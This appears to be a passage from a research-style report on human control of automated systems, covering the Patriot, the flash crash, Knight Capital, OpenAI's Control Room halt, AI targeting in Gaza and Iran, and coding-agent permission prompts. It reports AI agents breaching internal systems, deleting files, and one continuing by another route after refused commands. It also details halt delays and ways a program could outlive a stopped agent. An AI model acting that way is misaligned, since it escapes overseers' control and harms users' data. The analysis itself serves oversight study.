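After the F-18 shooting, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved each shot. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get such approval for a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

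If more had come, the delay could have killed people. According to the MIT slides, failing to fire could kill thousands, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the figures are 1,000 and ten, a crew that wants to minimise expected deaths should fire whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds about 1%. That threshold depends heavily on the warhead, and rises to about 33% if a missile would kill 20 people. Someone has to make that estimate before an alarm, because the crew can't work it out during one.

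### Five seconds in the flash crash

Financial firms let machines make fast decisions well before AI agents appeared. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. An investment fund was using a program to sell E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

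This rule was itself a limit someone had set in advance. In a normal market it would have kept the program from selling faster than others wanted to buy. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then began trading them with one another. That raised the volume without adding many buyers who would hold the contracts, so the program sold faster.

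FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group testified that the price then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in three minutes.

Nobody could have investigated the fall in five seconds. CME Group (2010) explained that the pause worked because it let traders enter, change or cancel orders, though programs presumably did much of this. People had exercised control earlier, when they designed the safeguard and chose its trigger.

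The order of events doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and the exchange had an interest in claiming that it did. Still, the fund's program kept selling as the price rose, until 2.51, so the recovery did not depend on that program stopping. Regulators' advisers also thought that the pause had worked, though FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports their worry that five seconds could be too short after major news.

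The pause did not protect the whole market either. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They also began a trial in which trading in an S&P 500 share would stop for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. That is long enough for a person to read the news or phone a colleague. Exchanges also have limits that stop the entire market. These halted American trading four times in March 2020, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

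### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had much longer than five seconds to act. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new software for sending orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old function on, so some of the morning's orders activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the number of shares a customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the rest. The server sent millions of orders in response to 212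 small customer orders, which led to four million trades in 154 stocks.

That is almost 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review individually. But the firm only had to decide once, to disconnect the system, and it had time to do so. Starting at about 8.01, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from.

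Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the system while it continued to trade. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This reactivated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff had to notice a breach themselves, using a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and ran late when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If these built up at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at $2 million would have prevented nearly all of the loss, and Knight already used such stops for some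 strategies in one of its trading groups.

### Competition for speed

Firms and armies often know that fast automation is risky and adopt it anyway, because a competitor may do so first. Suppose two trading firms each have a person spend two seconds checking every large order. If one firm drops the check, its orders reach the market first and get better prices, so the other has a reason to drop its check too, even though a person still needs those two seconds to judge an order well. Both firms then run a higher risk of an accident like Knight's, and neither has an advantage.

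Paul Scharre, who wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control with Horowitz, uses the term "flash war" for a military version of the flash crash, in which two sides' automated systems would react to each other and escalate before either government had decided to fight. For example, one navy's drones might mistake a manoeuvre for an attack and fire, and the other navy's drones might fire back within a second. Both commanders might have preferred slower systems but feared losing their ships while waiting for a person to approve a reply.

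This is an argument by analogy, since no flash war has happened. It also assumes that acting faster is always an advantage. A government that starts a war by accident loses far more than a few ships, so both sides have a reason to keep people in charge of the first shot. The restrictions on the Patriot show that a military can choose to be slower, at least after its own missiles have killed allies and when few enemy missiles are coming. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

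A financial exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, so no trader loses by waiting. Opposing armies lack this protection. They would have to agree on a pause in advance and then trust each other to observe it, most likely during a crisis in which each suspected the other of preparing to attack.

### Limits set in advance

When nobody can judge each action in time, people can still set limits beforehand on where a system may act, for how long, against what kinds of target and how much it may lose. Horowitz and Scharre use this argument to defend existing systems that shoot down rockets, and the commander in the desert example controls her one-hour operation this way. The argument is sound where the limits fit the situation, but the accidents show several ways they may not.

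A limit on target type applies to the system's classification of the target, which may be wrong. When the F-18 was shot down, the batteries were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Interference had produced something that looked like a missile, so the system stayed within its limit according to its own classification. Limits on place avoid this weakness because they do not require the system to recognise anything. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Even if the radio identification failed, these would help a pilot who could stay inside them.

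Limits can also outlast the conditions that made them sensible. Safeguard's logic was reasonable at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost anything approaching would be a warhead. Hawley calls the same logic "brittle" in the Patriot's crowded airspace, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The 9% rule in the flash crash worked only while trading volume was a fair guide to how many people wanted to buy.

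Limits set in advance work only for situations that somebody foresaw, but some limits require less foresight than others. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight responded by fixing that system, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only that exact problem from recurring. Those fixes could not have helped in August 2012, when an old function started running again, which nobody had imagined. A working limit on the account would have stopped the resulting orders, whatever had caused them.

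A loss limit works only if somebody knows in advance what form the harm will take and the system can count it as it happens. A trading firm can measure its holdings continuously, but nobody can count civilian deaths from the air as quickly or accurately, and a leak of private data may not show up for months. Stopping the system also has to be safe. A trading firm can disconnect a server and sort out its positions later, whereas an air-defence system that switched itself off after two doubtful shots might do so in the middle of a missile attack.

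### OpenAI's 35-second halt

AI developers now face the same problem with the agents they train and test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, set out the company's safeguards from training to public release. One is a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes this system, counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene".

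The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that each time a job asks the model for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. This is a better default than that of the Patriot's automatic mode or Knight's trading system, which both carried on unless someone managed to stop them.

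For comparison, Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second. If someone there had ordered a halt at the first sign of trouble and the order had taken 35 seconds to work, the firm would have lost around $6 million instead of $460 million. But nobody gave the order, and at OpenAI too, the time it takes someone to order a halt could matter more than the 35 seconds the order takes to work.

In August, OpenAI described monitoring tools that would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Staff would then have another 30 minutes to check for a false alarm. If those times still apply, an hour could pass between detection and a halt order, about a hundred times as long as the halt itself takes. Control Room can shorten this, because the models that monitor a job can pause it directly when they rate the risk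 as high enough. In those cases, people exercise control by deciding beforehand what should trigger a pause.

People cannot order a halt in response to behaviour that nobody has detected, and developers may not know what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that increasingly sophisticated behaviour in recent tests had forced AI companies to rethink some of their safety assumptions, citing a breach of internal systems by OpenAI's agents as one example.

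An agent built on a language model has to produce text before each step, so it acts far more slowly than Knight's server. If a step takes three seconds, one agent could complete about 12 steps in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect, and a thousand agents running in parallel could complete about 12,000. Even one step can do serious damage, such as deleting a database or sending a password to someone outside. A step can also start an ordinary program that needs no further output from the model, and refusing the model's next request would not by itself stop that program.

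OpenAI therefore also limits where its models can act. It trains its frontier models without internet access, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. While an agent is cut off from the internet, anything it does in 35 seconds stays on machines that OpenAI can inspect and reset. If an agent reaches the internet and starts a program on somebody else's computer, that program could keep running after OpenAI has stopped the agent.

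## What did human approval amount to in AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran?

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that an AI program picked out the workers' vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat. The US military rejected his claim for harm and never released the results of a second review.

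A human commander decided to attack, and those helicopters would not count as autonomous weapons. But the commander probably would not have known there was a decision to make if the program had not detected the vehicle.

### How software narrows the choice

A decision-support system for targeting does most of its work before the officer who approves a strike sees anything. It collects pictures, radar signals, intercepted messages and database entries, and its models search this material for things that resemble targets. The system labels and ranks what they find, and may also suggest a weapon, before showing the officer a short list.

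Suppose a program scans 100,000 vehicles and buildings and lists 200 as possible targets, and an officer removes 20. The program has made 99,800 of the 99,820 exclusions, even though her rejecting a tenth of the list looks like diligent review. Her map also won't show that a building is a school if no database marks it as one.

The weapon can be simple. A cruise missile flies to the coordinates it is given, and a rule about what a weapon may do after launch would not affect how those coordinates got onto the target list.

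People narrowed the choice for commanders long before computers did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, quotes an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. So a commander will always have to rely on someone else's selection. Her control depends on whether that selection is sound and whether she or anyone else can find out when it isn't.

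### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of machine-selected targets is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation of the war in Gaza for +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a suspect, and the number of suspects depended on where the army set that threshold. +972 reported that in the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes, for possible air strikes.

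The officers said the army had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. It then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. This was a standing permission, a single approval that covers a whole class of later actions. Officers did not have to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One of Abraham's sources normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

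According to the officers, the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so checking the target's sex would catch nearly every woman listed by mistake. It would catch none of the other errors the officers described, such as a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes, and the check could find only the women among them. (The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.) The hand-checked sample doesn't help find the rest, because it shows roughly how many names are wrong but not which ones.

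The army could have spent longer on each name. One person reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would need about 206 hours. At fifteen minutes each, the reviews would take 9,250 hours, which fifty officers working eight-hour days could finish in a little over three weeks. A suspect's location can change within minutes, but his membership of an armed group usually doesn't, so officers could have checked membership in advance. The short reviews reflected how quickly the army wanted targets and how many people it assigned to the work.

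The Conversation, summarising +972's reports, describes other systems used in the strikes. Habsora identifies buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" follows the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. The officers also told Abraham that the army had decided in advance that it could kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. An officer who spent an hour on each name would have caught more mistaken identities, but would still have applied the same human-made rule about civilians.

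The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

A week after Abraham's article, the Guardian reported on a recorded talk from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that starts from known members of a group and finds others who resemble them. He also said that people make the decisions. The talk makes the first part of the denial hard to accept as worded, because it confirms that the unit had such a tool before the war. But since the talk predates the war, it can't show how officers used Lavender during it.

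The second part of the denial conflicts less with the officers' account than it seems. A directive can require an independent examination while the officers who are supposed to carry it out spend 20 seconds on each name. The officers were describing Lavender's effective autonomy, which can be greater than the nominal autonomy described in the directive. But they are anonymous, and the 20 seconds is one person's description of his own habit. The army's logs could settle the matter, since they would presumably record how long each approval took and how many names the officers rejected.

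### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The project's main software platform, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources on one map. CSIS reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding the system data from 179 sources in 2024.

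A user of the system may see live drone video in which a computer-vision model has drawn a yellow box around a possible target. She can select the target and compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. She can then order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to involve eight or nine separate systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he also said Maven generates courses of action, which cover the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

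Analysts can also question a language model in ordinary English and use it to look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which is now in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. By the end of the first month the figure was 13,000, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

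A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long each review took, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared a fixed target months or years earlier. It is also unclear how many of the thousand came from the software. The Decoder, drawing on earlier press reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. Both could be true if the software proposed targets and people accepted them. The important facts would then be how many proposals people rejected and why, which the Pentagon has not published.

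#### The military case for it

The best evidence of Maven's productivity comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in American military history.

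Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, explains the gain by saying that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data from different places and only about 3% analysing it.

If software did all of the gathering, an army could use the same staff hours to analyse each target for about 33 times as long, or to handle about 33 times as many targets with the same analysis of each as before. It could also cut staff. In Scarlet Dragon the corps matched the old output with a hundredth of the people. In Iran the United States struck ten times as many targets in a day, so at least some of the saved time went into handling more targets.

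Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks this was also a strategic mistake. He told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war continued even though, by July, the head of Central Command was telling the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites.

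### Does the speed cost accuracy?

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the interface, which gives everyone the same live picture and lets people validate the AI's labels. This is plausible, because an analyst who has every source on one map can notice a conflict that she might miss when the sources are on printouts in different rooms. But letting people validate labels doesn't ensure that they do it well. CSIS gives no error rates, and the comparison with the 2003 cell concerns output.

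Even if CSIS is right, more civilians could die by mistake. Suppose 1% of the targets that reach final review are really civilian sites, and reviewers catch half of them. At 100 strikes a day, one wrong strike gets through every two days. At 1,000 a day, five get through every day, even though reviewers are just as rigorous. To keep wrong strikes to one every two days, they would have to catch 95% of the civilian sites. The war in Iran is so far poor evidence for the counterargument that faster strikes save lives overall by shortening a war.

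Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved a great deal since then. The figures also cover only object recognition in images, and a system can identify a building correctly and still have the wrong information about who uses it.

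Shabibi's study for Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, tries to measure how AI affected civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia. The military introduced Maven's algorithms there, at Baledogle Airbase, in December 2017, after training them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The study found that civilian harm rose after the introduction and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. Shabibi (2026) cites the same finding in the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, to counter advocates who say that Maven made targeting more accurate.

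The study can't show that Maven caused the rise. The military keeps secret how many strikes the algorithms aided, and if it was only one in twenty, the algorithms could hardly account for a large change in the total. At about the same time, in March 2017, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, which could have raised civilian deaths by itself. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The study does undermine the claim that Maven has a record of protecting civilians, since the people who make that claim have not published any comparison that supports it.

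### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and the ground beside it. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

As of late November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. An anonymous official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

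The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation published in September, based on information from Pentagon officials familiar with the internal inquiry. Калинин (2026) summarises it in *Провал разведки и технологий*, an article for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. The failures started long before the war.

For years, American military intelligence classified the school site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been part of a military compound, but it operated openly, and satellite pictures had shown for almost ten years that walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound. Nobody changed the classification, and according to a New York Times report that Gizmodo cites, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to Central Command.

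In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main military database, which planners used to choose targets. The United States had this information, which could have saved the school, for about seven years without the planners seeing it.

Maven was supposed to help with this kind of problem by combining otherwise separate sources. Some staff at Central Command expected it to automatically flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to people involved in the inquiry. If they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, they showed automation bias. A display that draws on more than 150 sources can easily look complete even when information is missing, whereas an analyst who has to fetch a printout from another room knows she hasn't seen it yet.

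Central Command's team for reducing harm to civilians could also have caught the error, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody from the team checked the Minab site before the strike. Bowman and Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR in March that only one post remained, and an official told them that the cuts followed from a decision by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

One person reviewing a thousand targets in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each. The team's original ten members would have had just under five minutes per target if they split the work. Neither seems long enough to research a building's history. But the site had been on file for years, so with enough staff the team could have started its research well before the war began.

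#### Did anyone get a warning?

Three sources gave CNN a different account of the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people repeatedly ignored them for "expediency".

In Bloomberg's account, staff relied on a warning they thought the software would give, while in CNN's, the software gave warnings and people overrode them. The two accounts may describe different programs, since The New Arab does not name the platform. They may also describe different kinds of warning. A program can easily flag every entry older than a certain date, but such an alert would not mention a school, and staff under pressure may stop reading the alerts if hundreds of entries carry one. Comparing an old label with a recent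 picture and reporting that they conflict is harder, and seems closer to what the staff in Bloomberg's account expected.

The remedy depends on which version is true. If the alerts appeared and people dismissed them, Central Command needed a rule against striking any site with an unresolved alert. That rule would have made no difference if no alert appeared.

### The software's part and the people's part

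Soon after the school strike in Iran, several reports suggested that AI was not to blame. Officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said human error was responsible.

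*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so the military did not need Maven to make such a mistake. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that the first picture and the first intelligence on a target are "just the start" of the work. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

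These reports are right that the error originated with people, who gave the school its label, left the label in place, stored the correction where planners wouldn't find it, and cut the team that might have checked. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a model misclassified an image of the school as a barracks.

Maven could still have mattered in the steps between the database error and the strike. By making it possible to strike a thousand targets in a day, it may have left less time to check each one. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small", though he was speaking of such systems in general and gave no figure for Minab. Maven also gave some staff a reason to think that the targets had already been checked. Bloomberg's sources listed excessive trust in Maven as one cause among several, alongside the faulty intelligence and the old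 pictures.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. This fairly describes who maintains the databases, but it leaves the same gap between engineers and officers as in the hypothetical captain's army. Palantir regarded stale data as the military's problem, while some of the military's staff thought Palantir's product would detect it. It is hard to identify anyone who meets the tracing condition by both understanding the system's limits and accepting responsibility for the result.

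Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a later Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the system after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It could probably have done some of this before February if anyone had required it, which supports Lewis's point.

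Several facts that would settle Maven's share of the blame remain secret:

- Did Maven recommend the school as a target, or only display an entry that planners had added years earlier?
- Did the officer who approved the strike see the age of the classification or a recent picture of the site?
- How long did the officer have, and how many other targets did the same person approve that day?
- Could Maven search the system that held the 2019 note?

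The investigators may know the answers. They sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a California broadcaster, said the delay since then came from a need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers.

Before Bloomberg's investigation appeared, witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). Their warning was general and not a finding about Minab, but the known facts of that case fit it. If the screen showed a military facility, whoever approved the strike could have had full authority to refuse but no reason to. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to consult something other than the entry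 on the screen.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. The new warnings in Maven should make that easier, as long as staff don't conclude that a target without a warning is safe to strike. But the warnings fix only part of the original fault, because Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. When it flags a school that an old entry lists as a barracks, someone has to change the entry by hand, or the school will stay on the list for the next planner.

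## Do people who approve the actions of AI agents restrain them?

An officer who approves a strike can judge only what her screen shows, and people who supervise AI agents face a smaller version of that problem many times a day. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Before some of these steps, it stops and displays a permission prompt, which is about the simplest kind of approval checkpoint.

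### What a permission prompt leaves out

An approval prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run and a few possible answers, such as "yes", "no" and "yes, and don't ask again". It doesn't show what the command will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user had asked it to replace one word with another in a small file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result. The user had to read the code to find out that it would change only one word. One of the answers would also have let the agent use the same editing command again without asking.

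A short command can be just as hard to judge. When an agent asks to build a project, the user sees a few familiar words, but a build often runs code that other people wrote. If any of that code is malicious, it can read the user's private keys. The prompt looks the same either way, so even a user who gives it full attention may lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, as the captain did with her coarse pictures.

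### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's Claude Code includes an automated check that can approve or block the agent's actions in the user's place. Before making it the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

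The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well at any point. The testers' decline fits "approval fatigue", the term Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* used in March for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

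The difference between the early and late figures doesn't quite prove fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures come from different people. Someone who approves without reading gets through fifty prompts faster than someone who reads, so such people may be overrepresented among the late cases. The early figure is more worrying. Testers who had seen few prompts still let five out of six dangerous commands through, so fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the failure.

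The published counts also allow an estimate of how much human approval adds to the automated check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed. Requiring both approvals for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. Testers stopped about one in seven of the commands that the check also blocked, but only about one in twenty of those it missed. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people were poor at catching the check's mistakes. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check would still have let 11% through, which here means 116 commands that the researchers had chosen because they were clearly dangerous.

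#### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers let it run for longer. It reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval did them no harm, and some may have reasonably assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated and had no product to ship, which should have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

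The study does not report a false-alarm rate for the testers. Anthropic had reported in March that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' work. In the same tests, the check missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The 89% figure therefore depends partly on which commands the researchers planted.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would produce such a gap even if their approval helped. The safety systems may also flag different kinds of session in the two modes.

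The people who stopped about 60% of overreaching actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Bad actions were also common, at seven out of 18. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command, written as code, in a long run of good ones. Either difference could explain much of the gap between the two results, but a designer can more easily change how prompts describe actions than how often bad actions occur.

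### Fewer refusals and fewer prompts

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. In March, the company reported 93%. Neither rate proves that users approve prompts without considering them. By comparison, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a better one, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure caution about safety. But users who reject two plans in five are probably reading them. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before the work starts and shows whether the agent has understood the job, which the user cares about. Later prompts cover individual commands, and a user who has just approved the plan may feel they have already made the decision.

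Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules covering a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

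The approval rate rose even though standing permissions should remove mostly routine prompts and leave the doubtful ones, which users might be expected to refuse more often. However, Anthropic may not have calculated the two rates in the same way. Standing permissions also make it harder for an employer to know how its agents are supervised. A company can adopt Claude Code because it asks before running commands, while half of the company's developers may have told it not to ask.

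Some of the consequences appear in the 290 public reports of agents misusing files that Zhong and colleagues collected, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of them, and the others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not yet exploited. Agents had overwritten source code, erased whole drives and leaked passwords. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described harm that could not be fully repaired.

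Zhong and colleagues list the user's review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. A few reports fall into both groups. A model or the software around it usually contributed too.

These reports can't show how often a prompt prevents harm, because somebody who stops a bad deletion has little reason to post about it. They also don't show that working without prompts is more dangerous. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks off. The two figures cover different products and dates, so their similarity is only a reason to interpret the 80 reports cautiously.

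### How developers decide

Many developers know that they approve agents' requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

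Approvers do care about risk. In the survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. That is a sensible way to ration attention, but it can miss dangerous requests that don't look dangerous, such as the build command with a malicious component.

A reviewer can also recognise and reject a bad proposal without preventing what she was worried about, because an agent that is refused one command will often look for another way to finish the task. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A user who won't let an agent open a password file may object only to that command, or may not want the agent to use the password at all, and a "no" button doesn't record which.

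Approvals can also be misread. Some experimental systems use a person's past answers to permission requests to predict what she would allow in future. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

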